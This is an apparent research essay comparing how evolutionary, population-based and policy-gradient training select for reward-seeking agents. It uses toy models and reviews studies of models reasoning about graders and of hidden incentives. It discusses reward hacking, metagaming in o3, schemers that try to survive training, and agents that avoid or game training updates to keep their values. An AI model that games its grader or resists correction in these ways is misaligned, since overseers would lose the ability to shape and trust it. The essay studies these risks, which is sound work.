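A simple calculation from evolutionary biology makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a population contains reward-seekers and task-pursuers, and each agent leaves copies in proportion to its average reward. Both kinds normally earn 1 per episode. In a fraction q of episodes an exploit is open, and a reward-seeker that uses it earns an extra g, while task-pursuers ignore it. Reward-seekers then average 1 + qg, so in each generation

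new ratio of reward-seekers to task-pursuers = old ratio × (1 + qg)

If q is 0, as in Turner's case, the factor is 1 and selection leaves the ratio unchanged. If an exploit that doubles the reward is available in one episode in a hundred, then q = 0.01 and g = 1, so the ratio grows by 1% per generation and doubles in about 70 generations. Reward-seekers that start as one agent in a thousand become half the population after roughly 700 generations.

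Seeking reward may also lower an agent's score, because the agent spends time working out what its grader rewards and sometimes guesses wrong. If this lowers the score by an average of c per episode, the factor becomes 1 + qg − c, and reward-seekers become a smaller share of the population whenever c is larger than qg.

| Episodes with an exploit (q) | Extra reward (g) | Cost of seeking (c) | Factor per generation | Effect on the ratio |
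|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 1 | No change |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.001 | Doubles in about 693 generations |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 1.01 | Doubles in about 70 generations |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | Doubles in about 7 generations |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 | Halves in about 69 generations |

The agent loses some reward in every episode by looking for exploits, but gains from the search only when one is available. A 2% loss per episode therefore outweighs a chance to double the reward in one episode in a hundred. Christiano's reply holds only if the grader's mistakes gain the agent more reward, on average, than it loses by looking for them.

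The times in the table assume that each agent's number of copies is exactly proportional to its reward. The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues keeps the top 20 networks and gives each the same chance of reproducing, so a small average advantage could have a quite different effect there.

The calculation also overstates the case for reward-seekers, because it compares them with only one kind of rival. An agent can also use an exploit out of habit, as the looping boat in CoastRunners did. Suppose a third kind of agent has no interest in reward but has learned habits that exploit 90% of the open exploits. With q = 0.01 and g = 1, it averages 1.009 against the reward-seeker's 1.01. The reward-seekers then need about 700 generations to double relative to these agents, instead of 70, and they would lose their advantage if pursuing reward lowered their average by just over 0.001. If the habits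 cover every exploit, the reward-seekers have no advantage.

When exploits are common, selection therefore favours agents that exploit, which may have little to do with whether they want reward. Wanting reward helps an agent most when the exploits are varied or keep changing, because a habit learned on one exploit doesn't help with the next.

### The same threshold under gradient training

Policy-gradient training has no population of rivals, but the condition carries over. Suppose one network can work in either way, and at the start of each episode it runs as a reward-seeker with probability p and as a task-pursuer otherwise. A single weight z controls the choice, and z is the logarithm of the ratio p/(1 − p). The network's average reward is

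F = 1 + p(qg − c)

and the slope of F as z changes is

p(1 − p)(qg − c)

Gradient training moves z up this slope. Reward-seeking becomes more common if qg is greater than c, and less common if qg is smaller. With no exploits and no cost, the slope is zero, so training favours neither direction. Selective breeding and policy-gradient training on the same tasks therefore have the same threshold.

The speed differs because of the factor p(1 − p) in the slope. When the network seeks reward in only one episode in a thousand, the slope is about 250 times smaller than when it does so in half of them. In the breeding population, the ratio of reward-seekers to other agents grows by the same factor however rare the reward-seekers are. A variant of gradient training called the natural policy gradient rescales the update and cancels p(1 − p), so this difference doesn't apply to all gradient training.

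Neither method can select for reward-seeking if no agent ever seeks reward. Pretraining matters because it can raise the starting value of p. In ordinary policy-gradient training, a higher starting value also makes p grow faster early on.

Real networks don't have a single switch between two ways of working. Training can change both at once through weights they share, and a thought about reward might affect only some of the decisions in an episode. The example still shows that the pressure Christiano described can also apply to gradient training.

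### Predicting motives from their effect on selection

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris generalised this kind of reasoning into what they call the behavioural selection model. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes the unit of selection as a cognitive pattern, meaning some computation inside an AI system that influences its actions. To predict which patterns will steer the system once people are using it, one draws a graph of what each pattern's actions cause during training, including whether the pattern itself survives into use. The patterns whose actions contribute most to their own survival are the most likely to remain.

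The post names three kinds of pattern that do well by this standard:

- Fitness-seekers aim at their own survival through training, or at something that closely leads to it, such as reward. The reward-seekers described so far belong here.
- Schemers want something else in the long run and try to survive training because that will give them the power to get it.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower aims that happened to pay in training, such as flattering the user.

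If a single behaviour gets the most reward in training, and all three kinds have learned it, they act identically there. A kludge tuned to the training tasks can get as much reward from exploiting a grader as a reward-seeker can. But if new opportunities arise later, a capable reward-seeker will look for new ways to obtain reward, while a kludge probably won't produce a competent plan unlike anything in its training. The post criticises people for often overlooking this distinction when they observe reward hacking.

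When patterns earn equal reward, the graph can't be used to rank them, and the result depends on which patterns arose and how much computation each one uses. The graph also doesn't show how the training process turned scores into weight changes. It therefore gives the same prediction for a genetic algorithm and a policy gradient that select for the same behaviour, and can't explain the difference if one produces more reward-seekers. Survival also depends on more than reward, since developers choose which models to release.

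The model leaves out a lot, as the post acknowledges. An AI system may reflect on its motives and revise them, which the post says could turn out to be the main influence on what such systems want. Motives may also shift during use, much as culture has changed what people want. The model is most useful for working out what selection alone would favour.

### Do gradient-trained models reason about their graders?

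Language models provide the best evidence on what gradient training produces. *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, published with OpenAI in March 2026) defines "metagaming" as a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story its task presents. Over part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training, metagaming became more common in tests of both alignment and capability. A narrower kind, in which the model reasons that it is in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests and stayed at zero in the capability tests. The model wasn't training on tasks like the alignment tests during this period.

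In a test that pressures the model to falsify a log, metagaming increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. Incentives did matter. The model's reasoning about being evaluated increased over training when the researchers told it that a high score on a quiz would block its release, but not when they said that a low score would.

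A model can reason about its grader without trying to please it. In another test, the model first answered a survey privately and then had to give a review board a copy of its answers. Over training, it reasoned more about oversight and what might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned behaviour ended close to where it began. The researchers also warn that they couldn't simply infer the reason for a misaligned action from the model's written thoughts.

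Thinking about a grader can increase reward without any exploit. Coding tasks often leave details unstated, and a model that anticipates the hidden tests may fill in those details correctly more often. In the calculation above, q should therefore include every episode in which attention to the grader earns more reward than attention to the task alone, even if the designers would be happy with the result. This would help explain why grader-directed reasoning spread over this stretch of training while successful reward hacking remained very rare, though nobody has measured q for this run.

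The strongest evidence that beliefs about a grader control behaviour comes from Højmark and colleagues. Besides the promise-breaking test, they ran a larger experiment on four snapshots of o3, using harmless choices of coding style such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot on documents that gave two parties conflicting preferences. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. Across 14 coding tests, the later snapshots favoured the grader's preferences more strongly over those of each other party. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, behaviour changed much less between snapshots.

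The rise was clear in short programming tasks and in the promise-breaking test, but results were mixed in two of the other main tests. The researchers considered whether later snapshots had absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chances to recall them. They concluded that none of the alternatives they examined adequately explained the results.

The researchers had also checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but in three of the four tests the copy that should have favoured users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to that copy's incomplete training, partly because the unmodified model already favoured the grader. Any constant bias in the method itself would matter less for o3, because the evidence there is the change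 between snapshots.

Much of this reasoning may never appear in writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a search for it inside the network. The researchers used a tool to turn internal activity at 50 random points in each coding episode into short written descriptions, which a Claude model then judged. Usually the descriptions indicated only a passive belief that something would grade the work, but in some episodes they indicated that the model was choosing actions to satisfy the grader. Both became more common during training, mainly in environments that Anthropic had classed as high-risk for this kind of exploitation. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

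The system card also describes the experiment that Højmark and colleagues cite, in which researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader. In the high-risk environments, the model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. The part of its reward that depended on behaviour also fell. Representing the grader had therefore helped the model earn reward in those environments, which is the advantage that Christiano's argument requires. The presentation of the model's solutions changed much more than their substance.

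These measurements come from a version of the model that differs in important ways from the one Anthropic released. The descriptions can also be wrong, although a second technique gave broadly similar results. In another experiment, when the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like ordinary use, the same habits became less common and the reward fell. Awareness of the grader declined only modestly, so something besides that awareness must also have been driving the habits.

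Safety training had uneven effects on o3. OpenAI found that between the late snapshot and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in the log test but barely changed in an impossible coding task, going from 62.1% to 58.3%. It rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the quiz where a high score would block release. The large fall in the log test may mean only that the model stopped writing such thoughts down. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a separate sample.

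Not everyone accepts that these models pursue anything. The LessWrong post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus obeys an overpowering urge, which would make it a kludge, because it is nearly impossible to get the model to act as if it were trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge. A reply to the post points to the experiments by Højmark and colleagues. These are a good answer for o3, because a fixed urge wouldn't reverse direction when the model's beliefs about its grader did, but they don't settle the matter for Opus.

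Pretraining may have supplied a reward-seeking character as well as the concept of a grader. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to play many characters during pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that account, reinforcement learning could produce a reward-seeker by bringing forward a character the model already knows, such as the student who cares only about marks, a fairly common figure in human writing.

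Whichever account is right, finding reward-seekers in a population of evolved language models wouldn't show that evolution had favoured them. Researchers would have to evolve models from one copy of a pretrained model, train another copy by policy gradient to the same score, and find a larger gap in the evolved models. The promise-breaking test would be poorly suited to this comparison because the late o3 snapshot already showed a gap of 78 percentage points, so the evolved models' gap could be at most 22 points larger.

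## Copying whole agents compared with crediting their actions

A policy gradient can't directly strengthen an exploit that the agent never tries. In a population, a member that uses the exploit can outscore the rest, and the training process can then copy that member over agents that never found the exploit. This is the best reason to expect population-based training to spread exploits that policy-gradient training would miss. It bears only indirectly on reward-seeking, because an agent may use an exploit out of habit rather than to get reward.

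Turner has used the same fact about exploration to argue that trained agents often don't maximise reward even in training. He imagined a glitch in the strategy game StarCraft that gives a million points to a player who enters a particular sequence of 300 actions. A policy-gradient agent would almost certainly never enter it by accident, so the million points would never affect its weights. He suspected that the agent would become even less likely to find the sequence during training, as it settled into strategies that already worked.

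### A rare exploit in one network and in a population

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, doing the task for a reward of 1 and using an exploit for a reward of 2. It takes the exploit with probability p, which starts at one in a million. As before, a single weight z, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), controls the choice, and the average reward has a slope of p(1 − p). With a learning rate of 0.1, each update is

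new z = old z + 0.1 × p(1 − p)

The exploit becomes as common as the task when z rises from −13.8 to 0, and the first update raises z by 0.0000001. Growth speeds up as p rises. Reaching two in a million takes about 5 million updates and reaching 50% takes about 10 million, but the rise from 1% to 50% takes only the last 1,100 or so.

These figures assume fixed rewards, no bonus for varied actions, and no other behaviour that shares weights with the choice. They also assume that each update uses the exact average gradient, so progress doesn't depend on which actions the agent happens to try. If each of the two actions has its own trained number, every update changes both, which halves the time to about 5 million updates.

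*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives the general rule behind the slow start. In this kind of policy, the number controlling an action grows at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the policy's average.

A third action can slow learning of the best action even more. In an example from *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), three actions have rewards of 0.1, 0.9 and 1, and the policy starts by taking them 94%, 5% and 1% of the time, respectively. Training first moves toward the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. If the 5% and 1% are swapped, the policy is close to the best possible after 100 updates. Honest work can delay learning of an exploit in the same way if it earns almost as much reward and is more common at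 the start.

Training can almost eliminate the best action even when that action doesn't start out very rare. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) tested an agent on a branching problem with 85 states and four actions in each, where the best action started with a probability of 7%. In at least one state, that probability fell almost to zero, and the agent stayed on a plateau for about 7 million iterations before it found the best policy.

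Now take a population of 100 agents under PBT. One always uses the exploit and earns 2, while the other 99 never use it and earn 1. After each interval of training, the outer loop overwrites the 20 lowest scorers with copies of randomly chosen members of the top 20. The expected number of exploiters then goes

1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 52, 72, 92, 100

The lone exploiter is always in the top 20, so each of the 20 copies has a one-in-twenty chance of coming from it, which adds one exploiter on average. The number of exploiters doubles each round until they fill the top 20. Then every copy is an exploiter, and the number rises by 20 a round until no other agents are left. Each figure is the expected count if the previous count was exactly as listed. In the first round there is a 36% chance that no copy comes from the exploiter, but this only delays the spread because the outer loop never overwrites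 it.

This sequence assumes that scores contain no noise, that a copy behaves exactly like the original, and that neither the altered settings nor the gradient training between rounds changes which agents use the exploit. Most importantly, it assumes that one agent already uses the exploit.

Nine rounds against 10 million updates is not a like-for-like comparison. Each round of PBT contains a whole interval of training, which can be millions of steps long for each member. The starting points also differ, because the exploit already accounts for 1% of the population's behaviour. Giving the single network the same start removes most of the gap:

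| Starting probability of the exploit | Policy-gradient updates to reach one half | Updates if growth didn't slow for rare actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10,000,000 | 138 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10,100 | 69 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1,080 | 46 |

The last column comes from a comparison between policy gradients and evolving populations by Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. The standard mathematical model of an evolving population is

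rate of change of an action's share = share × (its reward − the average reward)

Policy gradient's update has an extra factor, the action's own probability. Hennes and colleagues removed it with a one-line change, which makes a gradient learner behave like the population model. In the two-action example, z then rises by 0.1 per update, however rare the exploit is.

That speed requires the learner to see what both actions would have earned. A learner that sees only the reward for the action it took must weight each rare success heavily to make up for its rarity, by a factor of a million in the example. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the modified update therefore varies more than the ordinary one, whose extra factor cancels the weight.

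Mei and Osband change the update in another way, giving more weight to actions that are both surprising and better than average. Their method escapes the bad start in the three-action example much faster than the ordinary update, although they also constructed a case with shared weights in which it can get stuck. So the figure of 10 million updates applies to plain policy gradient, and other gradient methods may need far fewer.

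PBT also responds differently to the size of the exploit's reward, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. If the exploit earned 1.001 instead of 2, the noiseless population would fill with exploiters in the same nine rounds, while policy gradient would take a thousand times as long.

An exploit that becomes available late in training is also hard for policy gradient to learn. Hennes and colleagues used a coin-matching game in which the opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the policy-gradient learner had almost stopped playing tails, so it was slow to adapt. Adding a third action that always loses slowed it further. An agent that has learned to do its task honestly would be similarly slow to take up a newly available exploit, while a population could switch quickly if one of its members already used it.

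### Where the first exploiter comes from

Turner has compared careless arguments from selection to the reasoning of a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows no biology. The gunsmith concludes that wolves will eventually grow sniper rifles, because wolves with rifles would do much better than wolves without them. But no series of mutations leads from a wolf to a wolf with a rifle. Turner argues that a trait's advantage has no effect unless the training process can produce an agent with that trait.

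He allowed one shortcut, which is that if a population already varies in some trait, we can predict that selection can act on it without knowing what produces the variation. The shortcut applies to the population of 100 because it starts with an exploiter.

In a genetic algorithm, the first exploiter could come from random mutation. Suppose an exploit needs three changes to a network, and each appears in one child in a thousand. If every change raises the score a little, an algorithm with 1,000 children per generation can collect them one at a time. If they raise the score only in combination, one child will have all three about once in a million generations. Harmless changes sometimes survive by luck, which shortens the wait, but a population would still not find the StarCraft glitch, because 299 correct actions earn no reward.

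Under PBT, the first exploiter could arise because members start with different weights and settings and have different experiences. If each has a 1% chance of finding an exploit and learning to use it, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is about 63%. Copying can then spread the exploit to all 100, even though a single run would probably have missed it. The population also uses 100 times as much experience as a single run, but giving one network the same amount might not help as much, because a network that has nearly stopped trying an action learns little about it from further episodes.

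In both of these cases the exploiter's weights differ from those of its rivals. Pretraining can also produce variation within a single model, which may try an exploit once in a thousand attempts. That is enough for policy gradient to reinforce the exploit. But in a population of 100 copies of that model, every member uses the exploit equally often. One may outscore the others by luck, but copying it would change nothing because they all have the same weights. Policy gradient therefore has the advantage when every member uses an exploit occasionally, because it compares attempts by the same network. Copying selects between whole networks, so it has the advantage when a few members use the exploit all the time.

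Work on language models supports the idea that the results of training depend heavily on the starting model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simplified model that must choose the right step at each stage of a problem and is rewarded only for its final answer. Training makes the right step more likely if the starting model already picks it often enough. Otherwise, training can strengthen faulty reasoning that sometimes reaches the right answer. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes correct answers that are too unlikely to appear in a practical number of samples, although training can sometimes make them common enough to find.

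Training can also make a behaviour rare without destroying the ability to carry it out. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) measured how likely a language model was to produce each of 1,530 valid solutions to arithmetic problems at steps 25 and 275 of PPO training. The largest drop was in the probability of the first number, which determines what type of solution follows. When a short opening from another type of solution was inserted into the model's own failed attempts, it went on to a valid answer 17.6% of the time. A network might likewise remain able to carry out an exploit long after it has almost stopped attempting it.

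### How far small perturbations reach

ES tests whole networks, as a genetic algorithm does, but with small perturbations it shares much of policy gradient's difficulty with rare behaviour. If the reward changes smoothly with the weights and σ is small, then

F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σ × (ε · ∇F(θ))

where the dot means that each weight's slope is multiplied by its perturbation and the results are added up. Putting this into the ES update, which multiplies each copy's reward by ε/σ and averages, makes the first term vanish because ε averages to zero. The second term leaves ∇F(θ). This is the slope that policy gradient estimates by sampling actions, so if it is close to zero, both methods will hardly move.

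In the two-action example, suppose ES perturbs z directly. With σ = 1, the smoothed slope is only about 1.65 times the original slope of one in a million. With σ = 5, it is more than a thousand times the original, and about 0.3% of the copies use the exploit more often than not. But adding noise that strong to every weight of a large network would probably destroy its other skills. Even with σ = 5 and 30 copies per round, the number Qiu and colleagues used on language models, a copy that mostly uses the exploit would appear in only about one round in 12.

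Small changes to weights can produce large changes in behaviour. A slight tendency to move left, kept up for thousands of frames, can take an agent into a part of a game that it has never seen. *Back to Basics* (2018), from the University of Freiburg, used a simple form of ES to play Atari games, including Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms. In one solution, the agent finished the first level in a way that stopped the game from moving on to the next. The platforms blinked, and the agent collected close to a million points, compared with roughly 13,000 for another version of ES. The method's average was about 263,000 with a spread of about 433,000, which suggests that only some of the runs found the bug.

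Nobody had known about this bug, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of stories from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In another solution, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The agent scored points for the enemy's death without losing a life itself, so it could repeat the trick until time ran out.

The Q\*bert results don't show that ES is better at finding exploits, even though the game was already a common test for gradient-trained agents. The team didn't give a policy-gradient agent the same number of attempts and then count the bugs. The solutions also don't suggest that an agent was pursuing points. During the blinking, the agent seemed to wander aimlessly while its score rose.

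### Traits copied along with the winner

In the population of 100, every final agent inherits the first exploiter's weights. If the first robot to use an exploit also leaves every door open, after nine rounds all 100 robots leave doors open. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. Gradient training between rounds may remove the habit if it lowers reward, but puts no direct pressure on it if it doesn't affect reward.

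An agent's reason for using an exploit can spread in the same way. Suppose one in ten first exploiters is a reward-seeker and the rest act from habit. If the first exploiter's copies always take over the population, about one population in ten will consist entirely of reward-seekers and the rest will have none. The outer loop selects for the exploit in every case, and the outcome depends on which agent found it first. A researcher who evolved a single population and found it full of reward-seekers would learn little about what the method tends to produce.

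Policy gradient can also reinforce unrelated behaviour, as Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions, each labelled A or B, as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. Before reinforcement learning, the model played each character about half the time.

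The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions, but did not reward the use of either name. The model came to answer as Alice on practically every question. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, even though the questions were the same apart from the label. Alice's refusals on B questions were never rewarded, because this stage of training included no B questions. They became more common because they belonged to the character whose answers to A questions were rewarded.

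The same thing happened with 20 built-in policies, each of which answered three of six labels. Training on A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero. In another experiment, the policies refused questions dated after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions moved the model to the policy with the matching cutoff each time, but it never answered questions dated 2027. A policy that answered every year would have earned the same reward, but the researchers hadn't built one in. They designed the mixture to behave this way and used artificial labels, so the results show that policy gradient can do this, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

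Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed a mixture of fixed policies in which training changes only how often the model uses each one. Policies that earn less than the best ones disappear. If two policies tie for the best reward, the share of the one that was more common at the start grows relative to the other's while training is still displacing worse policies. So if a reward-seeker and a task-pursuer always earn the same reward, plain policy gradient can widen any relative lead pretraining gave one of them, while copying in proportion to reward would on average leave their ratio unchanged.

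### Agents that foresee how training will change them

Turner gave Christiano the example of an agent that was trained with a reward of 1 for each raspberry and now values raspberries. The agent then comes to a maze containing a blueberry that carries a reward of 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry will turn it into an agent that looks for blueberries, it can avoid that training update by staying out of the maze.

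One critic found this combination of abilities strange, because an agent that can predict how a large reward would change it should also be able to predict the reward and get it. The critic was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, would take the blueberry. Another participant defended Turner by suggesting that such an agent's plans also depend on its learned estimate of what is valuable, which may differ from the reward. The critic accepted that the two could differ but saw no reason to think they usually would.

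Steve Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, compared the agent with a person who avoids an addictive drug because they know what it would do to them. Someone then pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues seem to predict the opposite: an agent that likes raspberries but expects a high reward for blueberries would take the blueberries so that training would not change its liking for raspberries.

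Byrnes answered that the two predictions suit different kinds of training. He thought Hubinger and colleagues mostly had in mind updates at the end of each episode, which he compared to evolution, while his own comment was about an agent that plans with a model of the world and learns continually, as an animal does during its life. Suppose a creature inherits a liking for raspberries and wants as many eaten as possible. Under evolutionary selection, the creature should spend some time eating raspberries but put more effort into having many descendants, who will inherit the liking and eat far more. If learning during its own life could change what it wants, it should avoid drugs that would make it stop caring about raspberries.

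Another participant generalized this. When selection acts on whole policies, an agent spreads its values by earning as much reward as it can in every episode. When updates act on parts of a policy, the agent should earn reward for doing things it values and pass up reward for other things, even if that lowers its total reward.

Whole-agent selection gives a far-sighted agent a reason to seek reward whatever it ultimately wants. It would use an exploit if that improved its chance of being copied, and in training it would look the same as an agent that valued reward for its own sake. It would do this only if it knew how the outer loop works and cared about what its copies do later. Population-based training would give it conflicting incentives, because a high score spreads its weights but the gradient training between rounds may change what it values.

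It is less clear which half of the rule applies to policy gradient, because that depends on what a reward for taking the blueberry would strengthen. If it strengthens the thought "I should get blueberries", the agent gradually loses its original aim. If it strengthens "I should get blueberries so that I can get raspberries later", the aim survives. In the Alice and Bob experiment, policy gradient strengthened a whole character, including behaviour that had never earned reward. This suggests an aim could survive in the same way, although the experiment did not require the model to foresee its training.

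The participant who stated the rule also proposed a test, which they called "hare-brained". Researchers would train an agent with both kinds of update and label each episode with the kind that would follow. If the agent consistently earned more reward when the update would select among whole policies, it would probably be reasoning about its training. The test would work only if the agent understood and believed the labels, and a lack of difference could mean either that the agent had no foresight or that it had no values to protect. Researchers could also hide the labels and switch between the two kinds of update at random. This would force the agent to compromise and, the participant guessed, make it about half as successful at locking in its values.

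## Incentives that appear when a population-based outer loop is added

An outer loop can change which behaviour survives training even when no agent has any foresight. Krueger and colleagues showed this with some of the simplest learners. They took a learner that behaved as its designers intended, added PBT without changing the reward, and checked whether the behaviour persisted. Their experiment is closer than most work to a direct test of what selection among learners adds to the training of each one.

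Krueger and colleagues worried that a learner might improve its score by altering its own future inputs. Suppose a news site scores its recommendation system by how accurately it predicts what readers will click. The system can raise its accuracy by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict, but its designers wanted only the first. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the mix of inputs a learner receives that is caused by the learner's own behaviour. Designers sometimes intend this shift, as when a system warns drivers of a collision and thereby makes its own prediction false.

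A learner has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its score. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training. Otherwise it is revealed. Machine learning already relies on hidden incentives. For example, a model could score better by fitting itself to the test data, so developers hide this incentive by keeping those data out of training.

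Hiding an incentive from a system restricts it less than forbidding the behaviour. A recommender with no visible incentive to change its readers' tastes may still change them by accident, and it has no incentive to keep them fixed. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive, since people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

*Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier workshop version of the work by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, describes an outer loop as creating a hidden incentive. The later paper's word, "reveal", is more accurate because the extra score was always available, and the outer loop changes only whether training moves toward it.

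### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, the agent's opponent is its own previous action. The rewards are:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
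| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating, but it also puts the agent in the top row at the next step, which lowers its reward there by 1. In the long run, an agent that cooperates with probability c therefore averages (c − 1)/2 per step, which rises from −1/2 if it always defects to 0 if it always cooperates.

The agent's policy is a single number, which sets its probability of defecting. It observes nothing, not even its last action. REINFORCE adjusts the number, using a discount factor of 0. A discount factor γ multiplies a reward that arrives k steps after an action by γᵏ when training credits the action, so with γ = 0 an action gets credit only for the reward at its own step. Researchers call such a learner myopic. Cooperating costs 1/2 now and brings 1 at the next step, so the net credit for cooperating is

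γ − 1/2

At γ = 0 this is negative, and training pushes the agent toward defection.

The game stands in for cases like the news site, where designers make a learner myopic so that it has no reason to try to change its future inputs. An agent passes the test by defecting, because cooperating would mean giving up reward now for a better position later.

The PBT outer loop tunes the learning rate and scores each agent by its reward at the last step of the interval, so neither the inner update nor the outer loop sums rewards over time.

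The second test is a prediction problem. The learner outputs two numbers, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, as predictions of two random targets, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. Both targets average 0, so the best predictions for the current step are 0 and 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but if the learner's last prediction of y₂ was above 0.5, then y₁ is exactly 0. By overestimating the second target, the learner can make the first one trivially easy at the next step. The expected total errors per step are:

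- always predicting 0 and 0: σ² + 1
- always predicting 0 and just over 0.5: 1 + 0.5² = 1.25

The false prediction reduces long-run error whenever σ² is above 0.25. Gradient descent reduces only the current error, so on average it pulls ŷ₂ back toward 0. The outer loop again scores each learner on the last step of the interval.

Krueger and colleagues call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of software. A large system might not act on a revealed incentive because the behaviour is hard to learn. Here the behaviour is so easy that a learner should pick it up if training has revealed the incentive.

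### Plain learners pass and populations often fail

Without an outer loop, the gradient-trained learners passed both tests and almost never acted on the hidden incentive. With PBT, they often failed. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Cooperation appeared only when the population was large enough and the interval between outer-loop steps was short enough, and it became more common as populations grew and intervals shortened. They had predicted both effects, because a larger population is more likely to contain an outlier that cooperates and does exceptionally well, whose behavior copying can then spread, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to act.

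The interval between copies matters because REINFORCE pushes every agent toward defection during it. Suppose an agent starts out defecting half the time and has a learning rate of 0.1, in the middle of the range the researchers used. If each update equals its average value, the agent defects 53% of the time after 10 steps, 75% after 100 and 98% after 1,000. An outer loop that copies every 10 steps has only a small drift to reverse, while one that copies every 1,000 steps has very few cooperative agents left to copy. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models this kind of contest more generally, with gradient training and selection acting on a very large population at different speeds.

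PBT could also protect cooperation indirectly, by slowing agents' drift away from it. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same agent needs about 100 steps to drift as far as it otherwise would in 10. Agents with low learning rates therefore stay cooperative for longer, so an outer loop that copies cooperators may also spread low learning rates.

Since the reward stayed the same, the comparison is good evidence that an outer loop can select for score-raising behaviour that the inner update does not reinforce. It is not evidence of reward-seeking, because a policy that is a single number with no inputs can't represent reward or predict what will earn it. The outer loop selected a habit like the CoastRunners boat's.

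### A longer horizon or a lucky correlation

Krueger and colleagues proposed two reasons why PBT reveals the incentive. First, the outer loop can select for results over a longer time than the inner update covers. Second, an agent's current policy gives information about its previous action, and therefore about which row of the reward table it is in. They tested each explanation with an algorithm that had only one of the two properties.

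To test the longer horizon, they replaced PBT with a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop, which maximised the total reward over the last T steps. Starting from the same previous action, T steps of cooperation earn more than T steps of defection by

T/2 − 1

because cooperation costs 1/2 at every step and brings 1 at every step after the first. At T = 1 cooperation loses, at T = 2 it breaks even, and at T = 10 it gains 4. The agents indeed became more cooperative only when T was greater than 1. This outer loop has no winners to copy, so copying isn't necessary for an outer loop to reveal a hidden incentive. A policy gradient can do it too.

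But PBT led to cooperation even when T was 1, which a longer horizon can't explain. The correlation between an agent's successive actions matters here, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the last step, which adds 1 to its current reward. PBT compares the agents' rewards without separating the part due to the current action from the part due to the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate, until one switches to defecting. There is no gradient training, and after each step the outer loop copies the best agent over the worst. They describe the first two steps and say that the cycle then repeats. If each agent keeps its own history, however, as it does in those two steps, the same rules lead somewhere else:

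| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Effect of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | None, as agent 1 already defects |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | None, as agent 1 already cooperates |
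| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |

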